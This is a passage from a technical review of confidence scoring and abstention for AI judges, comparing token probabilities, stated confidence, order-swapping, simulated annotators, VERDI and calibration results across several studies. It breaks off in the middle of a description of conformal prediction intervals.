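On the first three datasets, the plain probability was about as good as five simulated annotators for all three judges, with differences of at most 0.02. On HH-RLHF, it was worse by 0.07 to 0.10, but a single prompt with examples made up most or all of the difference. In all 12 combinations of judge and dataset, the results for one simulated annotator were within about 0.02 of those for five.

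These results suggest that when simulated annotators help, the benefit comes mainly from the examples and much less from the averaging. HH-RLHF may benefit most because of its unusual standard, under which a harmless refusal can beat a more informative answer. Examples can show the judge when it should. A developer whose labels follow a house style or a safety policy has a similar reason to put examples in the prompt.

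The results also cast doubt on the largest gain in the original study. Jung and colleagues found that simulated annotators raised Mistral-7B's AUROC on AlpacaEval from 0.457, the score for predictive probability, to 0.632. When Jin and colleagues repeated the comparison, predictive probability scored 0.580 and simulated annotators 0.582. The samples and prompts may have differed, but an advantage that shrinks from 0.175 to 0.002 is unreliable. Jin and colleagues report verbalized confidence only for Mistral-7B, where it was slightly worse than predictive probability on all four datasets.

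The paper's own method does better than any of these scores but takes much more computation. A small neural network learns to combine the judge's probabilities from many prompts, each containing a different subset of the annotators' examples. It beat simulated annotators by 0.03 to 0.10 in AUROC. Five annotators with five examples each give 155 subsets, and the method as described runs the judge on every one for each new case. It also needs about 3,000 training examples per dataset.

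Jin and colleagues also ran cascades with the plain probability. In one with an 85% target, Llama3-8B passed its uncertain cases to Qwen2.5-72B, which passed its own to OpenAI's open-weight GPT-OSS-120B. With the plain probability, the cascade covered 56.2% of Chatbot Arena cases and met the target in 87.1% of runs. With five simulated annotators, it covered 51.8% and met the target in 90.2%. On AlpacaEval, the plain probability again gave slightly higher coverage but met the target slightly less often.

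On HH-RLHF, however, the cascade with the plain probability accepted 58.6% of cases and never met the target in 1,000 runs. With simulated annotators, it met the target in 46.9% of runs. Jin and colleagues attribute the failures to scores whose error rate does not fall steadily as confidence rises. That cannot be the full explanation, because the guarantee of fixed-sequence testing does not depend on the quality of the score. The calibration and test data may have differed, or the search may not have followed the published rule, so the HH-RLHF coverage figures are not a sound basis for comparing the scores.

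## Preference judging with Qwen2.5 and Llama 3.1

Badshah and colleagues, who presented SCOPE at ICML in 2026, found a wider gap between token probabilities and stated confidence than Jung and colleagues had. They tested four open-weight judges from 2024: Qwen2.5 with 7, 14 and 32 billion parameters, and Llama-3.1-70B. These models are far weaker than the best models of late 2026.

The researchers took answer pairs from MT-Bench, RewardBench and Chatbot Arena, removed ties and sampled 2,000 cases from each dataset. They set each threshold on a random half of the cases, tested it on the other half, and averaged the results over 1,000 random splits. The judges gave their verdicts without any reasoning and, with one pass per case, agreed with the human label 73% to 88% of the time.

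### Well calibrated and useless

Across the twelve combinations of judge and dataset, predictive probability had an AUROC between 0.658 and 0.799. Verbalized confidence had an AUROC between 0.450 and 0.502, no better than chance, but it had the lower ECE in ten of the twelve combinations. The table shows the results for Qwen2.5-7B.

| Dataset | Accuracy | AUROC, probability | AUROC, stated | ECE, probability | ECE, stated |
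|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MT-Bench | 73.1% | 0.658 | 0.497 | 0.239 | 0.146 |
| RewardBench | 75.7% | 0.727 | 0.496 | 0.210 | 0.128 |
| Chatbot Arena | 75.1% | 0.709 | 0.477 | 0.218 | 0.129 |

Qwen2.5-7B's stated confidence probably had a lower ECE than its predictive probability because it was closer on average to the judge's accuracy of about 75%. If a judge is overconfident in every bin, its ECE equals its average score minus its accuracy. On that assumption, Qwen2.5-7B's stated confidence averaged about 0.88 on all three datasets, and its predictive probability about 0.97.

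This is the clearest case so far of a score that looks calibrated but cannot support an abstention threshold. A developer who chose a score by expected calibration error (ECE) would have picked this one ten times out of twelve.

### Did the prompt cause it?

The prompt for verbalized confidence, given in the appendix, is the ordinary judging prompt with one sentence added at the end: "Provide a score between 0.0 (total guess) and 1.0 (absolute certainty)."

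This sentence doesn't specify what the score should measure, so a judge that has just compared two answers might rate the better answer instead of its own verdict. The sentence before it requires a strict verdict format with no place for a number. The scale is also wrong for a choice between two answers, because a pure guess is right half the time and should get 0.5, not 0. The scale error distorts ECE but cannot explain the low AUROC.

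Missing confidence scores may also have affected the results. Badshah and colleagues also tested Skywork-Critic-Llama-3.1-8B, which its developers fine-tuned specifically for pairwise judging. On all three datasets, its stated confidence had an AUROC of exactly 0.500, and its ECE equaled its accuracy minus 0.5, to within rounding. On MT-Bench, for example, the accuracy was 0.771 and the ECE was 0.271. A confidence score of 0.5 for every case would produce these figures. The researchers conclude that the fine-tuned model cannot report meaningful confidence, but the same pattern would appear if the model wrote no readable number and the code filled in 0.5. They don't report how often the other judges left the number out.

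The prompt is unlikely to be the whole explanation. On PKU-SafeRLHF, the same prompt gave an AUROC of 0.547 with Qwen2.5-7B and 0.582 with Qwen2.5-14B, so stated confidence was somewhat informative there. GPT-4-turbo reached only about 0.55 in the 2024 study. A clearer prompt might well raise these judges above chance, but their AUROC would have to rise by more than 0.15 to match that of predictive probability.

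### Averaging over both answer orders

In pairwise judging, predictive probability partly reflects which answer came first. Badshah and colleagues address this with bidirectional preference entropy (BPE), which takes two passes over a pair of answers, X and Y.

1. Show X as answer A and Y as answer B. Suppose the judge gives "A" a probability of 0.95. Its preference for X is then 0.95.
2. Swap them, so that X is answer B. Suppose the judge now gives "B" a probability of 0.45. Its preference for X is then 0.45.
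3. Average the two preferences, which gives $\bar{p} = 0.70$. This is above 0.5, so the verdict is X.
4. Compute the entropy of the average, which measures uncertainty:

$$s = -\bar{p}\ln\bar{p} - (1-\bar{p})\ln(1-\bar{p}) \approx 0.61.$$

Entropy runs from 0, when the judge puts all the probability on one option, to 0.69, when it splits the probability evenly. The equivalent confidence score is the larger of $\bar{p}$ and $1-\bar{p}$, here 0.70. The judge would have chosen X with a score of 0.95 from the first pass alone, and Y with a score of 0.55 from the second alone. If the two passes had given X probabilities of 0.95 and 0.93, the average would have been 0.94 and the entropy 0.23.

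The average does not distinguish a judge whose probability changes with the answer order from one that is consistently unsure, because 0.95 and 0.45 give the same result as 0.70 twice. Cai, Fan and colleagues (2026) point out in *DIAL* that averaging the probabilities is not the same as removing the order effect. In their model, an answer's position adds a fixed amount to the judge's log-odds in one order and subtracts it in the other, so averaging the log-odds cancels it. In the example, the log-odds of 2.94 and −0.20 average to 1.37, which gives a probability of 0.80 instead of 0.70.

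The choice between the two averages matters less for abstention than it may seem. If the order effect is the same size in every case, as Cai and colleagues assume for each judge, both averages rank the cases identically. The rankings can differ only when some cases are more sensitive to order than others. Neither team compares the averages as confidence scores, but a developer can compute both from the same two calls and test them on her own labels.

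### Small gains from the second pass

BPE had a higher AUROC than predictive probability in all twelve combinations, by 0.001 to 0.073. With Qwen2.5-7B, AUROC rose from 0.658 to 0.685 on MT-Bench but only from 0.709 to 0.711 on Chatbot Arena. BPE was better calibrated than verbalized confidence in only five of the twelve combinations, although Badshah and colleagues describe it as better calibrated than both predictive probability and verbalized confidence in most settings.

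The appendices contain three cases where the second pass lowered AUROC. It fell from 0.671 to 0.648 for Qwen2.5-7B on PKU-SafeRLHF, and for Skywork-Critic from 0.816 to 0.795 on RewardBench and from 0.711 to 0.703 on Chatbot Arena. Accuracy rose in all three cases, so the second pass may have corrected some errors that the score could already detect and left those that were harder to detect.

Swap-and-aggregate is an older method that makes the same two calls as BPE but only checks whether the judge picks the same answer both times. Both methods used the same verdicts, so any difference comes from replacing probabilities with votes. Swap-and-aggregate had a lower AUROC than BPE in all twelve main combinations, by 0.016 to 0.105.

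However, checking whether a judge gives the same verdict in both orders requires no logprobs. In the additional tests, swap-and-aggregate had an AUROC of 0.58 to 0.59 on JudgeBench, 0.64 to 0.68 on PKU-SafeRLHF and 0.70 to 0.78 with Skywork-Critic. Stated confidence never exceeded 0.582 in these tests. When a provider returns no logprobs, it therefore seems better to use a second call to swap the order, and accept only consistent verdicts, than to ask the judge to state its confidence. This check has only one useful threshold, so the developer cannot make it stricter if the consistent verdicts contain too many errors.

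### Coverage at a 10% error target

Each cell in the table gives coverage at $\alpha = 0.10$, first for an uncorrected threshold and then for SCOPE. The uncorrected threshold is set on predictive probability so that the observed error rate on the calibration half meets the target. SCOPE uses BPE and the error-budget rule.

| Judge | MT-Bench | RewardBench | Chatbot Arena |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 10.2%, 24.6% | 43.0%, 59.4% | 29.7%, 43.0% |
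| Qwen2.5-14B | 56.6%, 50.4% | 82.7%, 89.2% | 53.0%, 46.6% |
| Qwen2.5-32B | 42.6%, 50.2% | 95.7%, 98.3% | 53.2%, 55.1% |
| Llama-3.1-70B | 39.6%, 54.3% | 87.2%, 93.5% | 56.5%, 58.3% |

SCOPE accepted more verdicts than the uncorrected threshold in ten of the twelve cases. In the other two, both with Qwen2.5-14B, the uncorrected threshold accepted more, but with average error rates of 12.4% and 11.4%. Accepting every verdict with a predictive probability of at least 0.90 met the target in only one case, Llama-3.1-70B on RewardBench.

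The highest coverage, 98.3%, is weak evidence that the score is good, because Qwen2.5-32B hardly had to abstain. Its verdicts on RewardBench, averaged over both orders, were wrong only 10.6% of the time. A stricter target is much harder to meet. With a 5% error target on MT-Bench, SCOPE's coverage was 1.8% with Qwen2.5-7B and 7.2% with Llama-3.1-70B.

This comparison changes both the score and the rule, but the change of rule cannot have raised coverage. SCOPE's rule adds an extra error to the count in the uncorrected rule. On the same verdicts and scores, a search for the most lenient threshold would therefore accept at least as many verdicts without the correction. The gain must come from the second pass, unless the uncorrected method searched for its threshold differently. Badshah and colleagues do not describe that search in detail.

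The second pass improves the verdicts as well as the confidence scores. The normal model from the discussion of thresholds gives a rough estimate of how much each improvement adds to coverage for Qwen2.5-7B. On MT-Bench, accuracy rose by less than one point, and the normal model predicts coverage of 7% with one pass and 16% with two, almost entirely because of the higher AUROC. On RewardBench, accuracy rose from 75.7% to 80.7%. With AUROC held at 0.727, that increase alone raises predicted coverage from 35% to 55%, so better verdicts could explain the whole gain in coverage there.

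No experiment in the appendices applies SCOPE's rule to predictive probability, which would be the direct test. The closest is a comparison with Jung and colleagues' exact bound on MT-Bench, where the older method covered 17% to 23% of cases and SCOPE covered 25% to 54%. But the older method used the votes of simulated annotators as its score, so this comparison also changes both the score and the rule. The older method's scores also tie often, because five votes allow only three levels of agreement.

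### How steady the results are

SCOPE's error rates varied widely between splits. With Skywork-Critic on MT-Bench, the average was 9.8% with a standard deviation of 2.3 points, so probably almost half of the splits exceeded 10%. Some of that variation is due to chance in the test half. On JudgeBench, Qwen2.5-7B accepted only 2.3% of cases, and its error rate averaged 5.2% with a standard deviation of 8.6 points, so some splits must have exceeded 10%. *Judge, Retrieve, or Abstain*, a later fact-checking paper by the same researchers, uses the exact bound instead.

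The SCOPE paper recommends 200 labelled cases as enough for most of the method's coverage. Average coverage does level off early. For Qwen2.5-7B on MT-Bench, it was 18.9% with 50 labels, 23.4% with 200 and 24.8% with 1,000. But 18.9% of 50 cases is between nine and ten verdicts, and SCOPE's rule needs at least ten, so the average must combine splits that accepted a fair number of verdicts with splits that accepted none.

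Wrong labels reduce coverage sharply. When the researchers flipped 5% of the calibration labels at random, Llama-3.1-70B's coverage on MT-Bench fell from 54.8% to 14.7%. With 10% flipped, it fell to 2.2%. If $e$ is the true error rate among accepted verdicts, 5% random flips make it appear to be

$$0.95e + 0.05(1-e) = 0.05 + 0.9e.$$

The true error rate must be at most 5.6% for the apparent rate to stay within 10%, and the measured rates at this noise level were between 4.6% and 5.6%. With 10% of labels flipped, even perfect verdicts would appear to have a 10% error rate. A 10% target is therefore realistic only if well under 10% of the labels are wrong.

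Thresholds set on easy material also failed on hard material. Badshah and colleagues set a threshold for Qwen2.5-32B on RewardBench and applied it to Chatbot Arena, where it accepted 97.7% of the verdicts and 20.3% of those were wrong. When they set the threshold on Chatbot Arena and applied it to RewardBench, the error rate was only 3.8%, but coverage fell from 98.2% to 71.3%.

### The conflict over simulated annotators

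Badshah and colleagues also tested simulated annotators on the two smaller Qwen judges, using five prompts of five examples each. The AUROC was between 0.594 and 0.689. Predictive probability from a single pass without examples had a higher AUROC in all six combinations of judge and dataset. In 2024, Jung and colleagues had found that simulated annotators did better in all six of their combinations.

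The 2024 formula averages the probabilities from the five prompts, whereas Badshah and colleagues used the share of prompts that chose the winning answer. They may have followed the introduction of the 2024 paper, which calls the score an "agreement ratio".

Counting votes discards the size of each probability. In the earlier example of simulated annotators, four of five prompts favoured answer A, with an average probability of 0.80. Suppose the five probabilities in another case are 0.55, 0.60, 0.52, 0.30 and 0.58. The vote is again four to one, but the average is only 0.51. Vote counting gives both cases a score of 0.8, so no threshold on that score can separate them.

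Ba, Mancenido and Pan (2026) measured this loss on panels of 5 to 17 different judges in *Can We Trust This Evaluation?* They predicted when the panel's majority verdict was wrong from either the entropy of the judges' average probability or the entropy of their votes. The entropy of the average probability had the higher AUROC on all five benchmarks, by 0.030 to 0.061. On Chatbot Arena, it scored 0.674 against 0.625. Simulated annotators use one model with different prompts instead of different models, but votes lose information in the same way.

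Vote counting could therefore account for much of the conflict, especially if simulated annotators have only a small advantage over a plain prompt to begin with. When Jin and colleagues averaged probabilities with Qwen2.5-72B, five simulated annotators and a plain prompt had nearly the same AUROC on three of four datasets. If vote counting lowered the annotators' AUROC by a few hundredths, they would fall below the plain prompt, as they did in the SCOPE experiments.

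Other differences may also have contributed. The two studies share no judges, and their AUROC comparisons share no datasets. The "annotators" in SCOPE's experiments were random sets of examples from a pool of 50, while the 2024 study used each real person's own choices where it could. This last difference probably matters little, since using individual rather than majority labels raised AUROC by at most 0.005 in the 2024 study. Averaging the probabilities from SCOPE's five prompts would be the decisive test, but Badshah and colleagues do not report it.

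Their other test of vote counting is harder to interpret. They sampled five verdicts per case at a temperature of 0.7 and used agreement among them as the confidence score. With Qwen2.5-7B on MT-Bench, this score had an AUROC of 0.413, worse than chance, but the majority verdict was right 84.3% of the time, compared with 73.1% for a single pass. A vote over repeated samples of the same short answer should mostly reproduce the single-pass verdict, so an 11-point gain suggests something else changed, perhaps the prompt or the use of reasoning.

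### Judging dialogue

Cheng and colleagues compared the same confidence scores on open-ended conversation. They took 100 contexts from each of three datasets: ESConv (emotional support), MSC (social chat over several sessions) and DREAM (short dialogues from English exams). Four open models with 7 to 12 billion parameters wrote a reply to each context, which gave 1,800 pairs of replies for three annotators to label. The same four models served as judges. For tests with a single judge, the researchers used the most accurate one, which on average was Gemma 3 12B. The table shows the area under the ROC curve, with accuracy in brackets.

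| Score | ESConv | MSC | DREAM |
|---|---|---|---|
| Predictive probability | 0.937 (87.3%) | 0.692 (65.4%) | 0.796 (72.0%) |
| Average over both orders | 0.913 (85.4%) | 0.743 (66.3%) | 0.809 (72.8%) |
| Stated confidence | 0.880 (76.9%) | 0.699 (64.1%) | 0.791 (66.2%) |

These areas are probably not comparable with the AUROCs above. The score in this study is positive when the judge prefers the first reply and negative when it prefers the second, and the area appears to measure how well that score predicts which reply people preferred. If so, an accurate judge gets a large area even if its confidence never varies. With errors spread evenly over both replies, a judge with constant confidence would get an area equal to its accuracy.

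On that reading, stated confidence was informative here, because its area exceeded its accuracy by 0.06 to 0.13. This supports the suspicion that SCOPE's chance-level figures are partly due to its prompt or its particular judges.

The second order again helped only modestly. It raised the area on MSC and DREAM, lowered it on ESConv, and increased coverage by 0.2 to 3.2 points. Cheng and colleagues conclude that position bias has become a minor problem for such judges when the score comes from logits.

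The 10% target applies to errors as a share of all cases. With predictive probability on MSC, the judge accepted 34.6% of cases, and wrong accepted verdicts made up 10.3% of all cases. About 30% of the accepted verdicts were therefore wrong, only slightly below the 34.6% error rate with no abstention.

Calling the same judge three times with differently worded prompts worked better. Each call abstained if its probability was too close to 0.5, and the system accepted a verdict only when at least two calls agreed on it. Coverage rose from 81.5% to 97.3% on ESConv, from 34.6% to 49.5% on MSC and from 46.3% to 56.6% on DREAM. The error rate among accepted verdicts on MSC also fell, to about 20%. Voting works here because a call with a weak preference abstains instead of counting as much as a call with a firm one.

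Replacing the three calls with calls to three different models lowered coverage under the same voting rule, to 84.6%, 36.4% and 44.9%. Models spread their probabilities differently, so a suitable threshold might be 0.05 from the midpoint for one and 0.20 for another. With a shared threshold, the model with the narrower range almost always abstains. Cheng and colleagues give each model its own threshold, then scale all three by a common factor until the panel meets the target. This raised coverage on MSC to 46.2%, still below the 49.5% from three calls to the best judge.

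## Judges that check facts and judges that give ratings

When a judge checks whether a source supports a claim, the labels are "yes" and "no", and the confidence score is the larger of their normalised probabilities, $p(\text{yes})$ and $1 - p(\text{yes})$. *Auditing the Judge* (2026) uses $p(\text{yes})$ itself as a baseline score. The AUROC of $p(\text{yes})$ can be high just because the judge is accurate, as can the area under the curve that Cheng and colleagues appear to report for dialogue. A developer who wants to know when to abstain therefore has to compute AUROC on the confidence score.

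### Scores above 0.999

Qi and colleagues at the job site Indeed tested GPT-4.1-mini as a judge on three public benchmarks. The judge wrote a step-by-step analysis and returned its verdict as JSON. Between 99.4% and 100% of the verdict probabilities were above 0.999.

| Benchmark | Question for the judge | Cases | AUROC, probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| SummEval | Is the summary consistent with the news article? | 1,681 | 0.371 |
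| FEVER | Does the Wikipedia passage support the claim? | 500 | 0.523 |
| SciFact | Does the biomedical abstract support the claim? | 500 | 0.511 |

The researchers' explanation, that saturation reduces the score to a constant, is incomplete. AUROC depends only on the order of the scores, so 0.9991 and 0.99999 can separate a wrong verdict from a right one as well as 0.6 and 0.9 can. Saturation destroys the ranking only when scores tie, for example because of rounding.

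Ties probably caused the result on SciFact, because the reported margin is only ±0.01. Without ties, an AUROC near 0.5 on 500 cases would have a standard error of at least 0.026 by the Hanley–McNeil formula. On FEVER, about 5% of the errors had scores of 0.999 or lower, compared with at most 0.6% of all verdicts. A low score was therefore a warning sign, but appeared too rarely to be of much use.

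Where ties are the problem, a developer with logprobs could try the digit-weighted stated confidence of Merdjanovska and colleagues instead.

### Reversed scores

Tied confidence scores pull AUROC towards 0.5, so they cannot explain GPT-4.1-mini's AUROC of 0.371 on SummEval. The model must have tended to give its wrong verdicts higher probabilities than its right ones.

One possible cause is a difference between "yes" and "no" verdicts. Suppose a judge gives 100 "yes" verdicts, of which 20 are wrong, and 100 "no" verdicts, of which 5 are wrong. Every "yes" has a higher probability than every "no", but within each group, probability is unrelated to correctness. The AUROC is then 0.33, only because the judge assigns higher probabilities to the label it gets wrong more often. A developer can check for this by computing AUROC separately for each label, and can correct for it by setting a separate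 threshold for each.

She can also reverse the score, which turns an AUROC of 0.371 into 0.629. The table shows the effect of this reversal for all four judges whose token probabilities the researchers tested on SummEval. VERDI is the researchers' own method, explained below.

| Judge | Probability | Reversed | VERDI |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1-mini | 0.371 | 0.629 | 0.717 |
| Qwen3.5-4B | 0.373 | 0.627 | 0.681 |
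| Qwen3.5-9B | 0.417 | 0.583 | 0.654 |
| Qwen3.5-27B | 0.325 | 0.675 | 0.637 |

For the largest Qwen model, the reversed probability would have beaten VERDI. On FEVER, reversing the probability would have helped less because the Qwen models' AUROCs were between 0.421 and 0.494.

Reversing the probabilities is legitimate only if the developer learns the direction on one set of labels and confirms it on another, for each task. On Indeed's own data, GPT-4.1-mini's probabilities always had an AUROC above 0.6, so reversing them would have ruined a useful score. Platt scaling handles the direction automatically, since it can learn a negative slope. It could have helped on SummEval, although Qi and colleagues claim that it could not have because the probabilities hardly varied.

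### Confidence from the written analysis

VERDI takes its confidence score from the judge's analysis and needs no extra call. The prompt tells the judge to list the claims in a text, check each against the source, and then give a verdict. Software extracts three signals from the result:

- **Step-verdict alignment** is the share of steps with a conclusion that agrees with the final verdict.
- **Claim-level margin** is the share of claims on the majority side, for example 0.67 if the judge confirms two of three.
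- **Evidence grounding** is the share of quoted text that really appears in the source, weighted by length. A quotation counts if at least 80% of its words match.

A logistic regression trained on labelled cases combines these with four simpler counts: the length of the analysis, hedging words such as "partially", negations and quotations.

Suppose a text makes three claims about a job applicant, two supported by the CV and one invented. The right verdict is "no", but only one of the three steps agrees with it, so the alignment is 0.33. (The paper's appendix gives 0.67 for such a case, which contradicts its own definition.) If the text had nine true claims and one invented one, "no" would still be right, but the alignment would be 0.1. Low alignment is therefore a poor sign that a "no" verdict is wrong. It is more useful for "yes" verdicts, because a single failed claim contradicts them.

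The signal also misses errors in which the judge misreads the evidence and then reasons consistently. On FEVER, 59% of the errors had an alignment of at least 0.8.

### How much the three signals add

VERDI's AUROC was 0.717 on SummEval, 0.737 on FEVER and 0.910 on SciFact. CoT-UQ, a method that samples five chains of reasoning, scored lower than VERDI on the same 500 cases from each benchmark, with 0.652 against 0.667 on SummEval and 0.582 against 0.737 on FEVER.

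The comparison with token probability is less fair because the researchers fitted only VERDI to labelled cases from each benchmark. They tested it by cross-validation, but did not also fit the token probabilities.

Their ablation also suggests that much of the regressions' performance comes from the simple counts. The table gives AUROCs for regressions on different groups of features. "Company" means Indeed's own data.

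| Features | Company, GPT-4.1-mini | Company, GPT-5.4-mini | SummEval | FEVER |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Three signals | 0.715 | 0.689 | 0.565 | 0.704 |
| Four counts | 0.843 | 0.717 | 0.629 | 0.690 |
| All seven | 0.832 | 0.754 | 0.642 | 0.750 |

Adding the three signals to the counts changed AUROC by between −0.011 and 0.060. The best single feature on FEVER was the number of negations, with an AUROC of 0.718. An analysis that ends in "no" probably contains more negations, so this count may partly reflect which verdict the judge gave. If the judge is less reliable on one label, the regression can then use the count to predict errors. The researchers did not test the obvious comparison, a regression on the verdict label and its probability.

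The fitted weights do not transfer well between datasets either. When the researchers trained the regression on one dataset and tested it on another, AUROC ranged from 0.517 to 0.761. Transfer between judges worked better. Weights fitted on GPT-4.1-mini's analyses gave an AUROC of 0.660 to 0.693 on the Qwen models' analyses. A developer using VERDI should fit it on her own labels, which must be separate from the calibration set.

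The prompt may be worth copying even without the confidence score. Checking claims one by one raised GPT-4.1-mini's accuracy from 80.5% to 88.1% on one of the company's factual criteria and from 79.2% to 89.2% on another.

### The company's own criteria

Indeed's data has about 476 human-labelled cases for each criterion. The next table compares the three scores for GPT-4.1-mini, with error counts estimated from the reported accuracy.

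| Criterion | Errors | Probability | Stated | VERDI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Contains claims about the applicant | 6 | 0.912 | 0.851 | 0.806 |
| Those claims are accurate | 57 | 0.716 | 0.632 | 0.825 |
| Job details are accurate | 85 | 0.706 | – | 0.915 |
| Skills are relevant | 51 | 0.840 | 0.610 | 0.877 |
| Text is plausible | 41 | 0.905 | – | 0.905 |
| Grammar is sound | not given | 0.995 | – | 1.000 |
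| Text does not overpromise | 19 | 0.602 | 0.735 | 0.459 |

The same model and the same kind of score that failed on the public benchmarks did well here. Saturation seems to have been milder. When the model judged the accuracy of claims, the average token score was 0.044 higher for right verdicts than for wrong ones. If all the probabilities had been above 0.999, the averages could have differed by at most about 0.001.

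Several of these AUROCs are calculated from very few errors. With six errors, each one accounts for a sixth of the AUROC, so moving one from the bottom of the ranking to the top would lower it by 0.17, more than the gap between the best and worst scores in the first row. The grammar results are probably even less certain, since GPT-5.4-mini made only about three errors on that criterion. It made about two on whether claims were present, so VERDI's AUROC of 0.902 there means little. The 19 errors on overpromising are also too few to establish that stated confidence is the best score for such questions.

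Token probability outperformed stated confidence most clearly on the relevance of skills, where it led by 0.23. Its lead of 0.084 on the accuracy of claims could be due to chance.

VERDI's largest lead over token probability was on job details, but a change of prompt complicates that result. The claim-by-claim prompt was stricter than the standard behind the labels, and accuracy fell from 95.6% to 82.1%, so about three-quarters of the errors appeared only with the stricter prompt. Qi and colleagues regard many such disagreements as outdated labels, and a review confirmed 67 outdated labels across the criteria. On job details, VERDI may mainly have learned to recognise cases where the new prompt departs from the old labels. That helps with revising labels, but it is a different task from finding the judge's mistakes.

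### Sending doubtful checks to people

GPT-5.4-mini returned no logprobs while reasoning, so VERDI was the only score the researchers tested on it. They chose the threshold that maximised the share of errors caught minus the share of correct verdicts flagged.

| Criterion | Error, all verdicts | Coverage | Errors caught | Accepted-set error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claims are accurate | 17.0% | 82.4% | 71.1% | 4.7% |
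| Job details are accurate | 16.3% | 77.1% | 87.7% | 2.9% |
| Skills are relevant | 11.7% | 77.8% | 79.3% | 3.2% |

These are strong results for a score that needs no extra call. The error rate among accepted cases fell by more than two-thirds on every criterion, with about one case in five sent to human review. The figures in the first row are slightly inconsistent, because catching 71.1% of the errors would leave an error rate of about 6%.

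The results may also be somewhat optimistic, because Qi and colleagues do not mention separate data for choosing the threshold. They do leave some margin for this, though. With around 300 accepted verdicts per criterion, the exact bound would be below 10% on all three if the developer had fixed the threshold in advance.

### Stated confidence on hard comparisons

JudgeBench also tests objective correctness, by having the judge choose the correct one of two answers. Tian, Han and colleagues (2026), in *Overconfidence in LLM-as-a-Judge*, tested 14 models on 350 of its pairs, which cover knowledge, reasoning, maths and code. The models included GPT-4.1, Claude Sonnet 4 and DeepSeek-R1, which date from 2025 and are older than today's best models.

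The researchers obtained confidence in three ways. They had the judge state a number from 0 to 100 alongside its verdict, sampled ten verdicts and took the majority's share, or read the token probability. Of the eight models with results for all three methods, six had a lower ECE with stated confidence than with token probability. GPT-4.1 was one of the six, with an ECE of 0.264 for stated confidence and 0.345 for token probability.

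Some of the ECEs are hard to interpret. Mistral-Nemo had an ECE of 0.742 and was right only 20.3% of the time, but guessing between two answers should be right 50% of the time. The researchers may have counted a pair as right only if the judge chose the correct answer in both orders, in which case guessing would be right 25% of the time. Comparing confidence in one verdict with success on two would make every judge look more overconfident than it is.

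They also propose a measure called the TH-Score, which considers only verdicts with very high or very low confidence:

$$\text{TH} = (e^{a-0.5} - 1) \times s$$

Here $a$ is the accuracy of verdicts with a confidence above 90 or below 10, and $s$ is the percentage of all verdicts that fall in those ranges. In a choice between two answers, a confidence below 10 makes no sense, so the TH-Score effectively combines coverage and accuracy at a threshold of 90.

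Combining accuracy and the share of cases accepted into one score can hide whether a judge meets a developer's error target. A judge that accepts every case and is right 70% of the time scores 22.1, while one that accepts 30% of cases with no errors scores only 19.5, although only the second meets a 10% error target. Many of the published scores are also half of what the formula gives.

The coverage and accuracy figures behind the TH-Scores are more useful than the scores themselves. Each cell below gives coverage and then the error rate among accepted verdicts at three thresholds. The last column gives AUROC, estimated from these counts and the judge's overall accuracy, with verdicts between two thresholds treated as tied.

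| Judge | Above 85 | Above 90 | Above 95 | AUROC, estimated |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 | 77.4%, 13.3% | 64.9%, 9.3% | 3.7%, 0% | 0.78 |
| GPT-4.1 | 74.3%, 30.8% | 38.0%, 16.5% | 1.1%, 0% | 0.69 |
| GPT-4.1-mini | 68.6%, 37.5% | 13.7%, 16.7% | 0%, – | 0.63 |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 74.3%, 51.5% | 43.1%, 46.4% | 22.0%, 48.1% | 0.63 |
| Mistral-Nemo | 94.9%, 79.5% | 88.9%, 80.4% | 12.9%, 64.4% | 0.54 |

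(The paper's main results attach DeepSeek-R1's TH-Score to Qwen3-235B and vice versa, so the first row may belong to the Qwen model. The estimate would be about the same.)

Stated confidence ranked the stronger judges' verdicts fairly well here, whereas Badshah and colleagues found chance-level AUROCs with Qwen2.5 and Llama 3.1. The prompt may have helped, because it included an explicit request for a confidence score for the selection and a field for that score in the reply.

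Even so, coverage falls in large steps. GPT-4.1's error rate is still above 10% at a threshold of 90, and only four verdicts remain at 95. DeepSeek-R1 comes closest to a usable result, with 21 errors among 227 accepted verdicts at a threshold of 90. That meets a 10% target on the sample, but the exact upper bound on the error rate is about 12%.

To reduce overconfidence, Tian, Han and colleagues have one model read the verdicts and explanations of several judges. With Qwen3-235B in this role, accuracy rose from 77.4% to 86.3% and ECE fell from 0.118 to 0.064. However, each case then needs a call to every judge and another to the model that reads their output.

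### Checking each step of a solution

A judge can also check a solution step by step. In *ConfProBench*, Zhou, Chang and Wu (2025) tested this with 1,200 school and competition problems in maths, physics, chemistry and biology, many of them with images. They gave 14 model configurations, including GPT-4o, GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Flash, the correct final answer and a student model's solution. The judge wrote the probability that each step was correct. A probability of at least 0.5 counted as a "correct" verdict, and the confidence score was the larger of the probability and 1 minus the probability.

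To measure robustness, the researchers replaced words with synonyms, changed the sentence structure or altered the image, without changing the meaning. Confidence moved by more than 0.01 on between 16% and 62% of steps, depending on the model, and by more than 0.2 on at most 9% of steps. Small shifts matter when many scores lie close to a threshold, but a stable judge may still fail to separate right steps from wrong ones. Qwen2.5-VL-3B was among the more stable judges, yet on average it gave wrong steps a probability only 0.03 lower than it gave right ones. For Gemini 2.5 Flash, the difference was 0.48.

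Zhou and colleagues report that GPT-4o's overall expected calibration error (ECE) was only 0.019, but that its ECE was 0.105 for the "correct" class and 0.769 for the "incorrect" class. For the other models, ECE for the "incorrect" class was between 0.820 and 0.922. They conclude that the judges are badly calibrated on wrong steps.

That reading of the figures cannot be quite right. Gemini 2.5 Flash had an ECE of 0.876 on the "incorrect" class. If this class contained all the wrong steps, the model could have labelled at most 12% of them correctly. Its macro F1, which averages how well it identified right and wrong steps, would then have been at most about 0.61, but the paper reports 0.817.

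The numbers would fit if the researchers had grouped steps by whether the verdict was right. The ECE of the wrong verdicts would then be their average confidence, because their accuracy is zero. On that reading, GPT-4o's average confidence was 0.895 when it was right and 0.769 when it was wrong, the widest gap of any model. Gemini 2.5 Flash's averages were 0.936 and 0.876. Stated confidence would therefore be somewhat informative for the stronger judges and nearly useless for the weakest, but we can't be sure without AUROCs.

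### Intervals instead of abstentions

With ratings, a developer does not have to choose between accepting a 4 and discarding it. She can report a range, such as 3 to 5, that probably contains the human rating. Conformal prediction is a method for setting the width of such ranges from labelled examples. The simplest version has three steps:

1. For each of $n$ calibration cases, compute the gap between the judge's rating $\hat{y}$ and the human rating $y$.
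2. Sort the gaps and take the one at position $\lceil (n+1)(1-\alpha) \rceil$ from the smallest. Call it $\hat{q}$.
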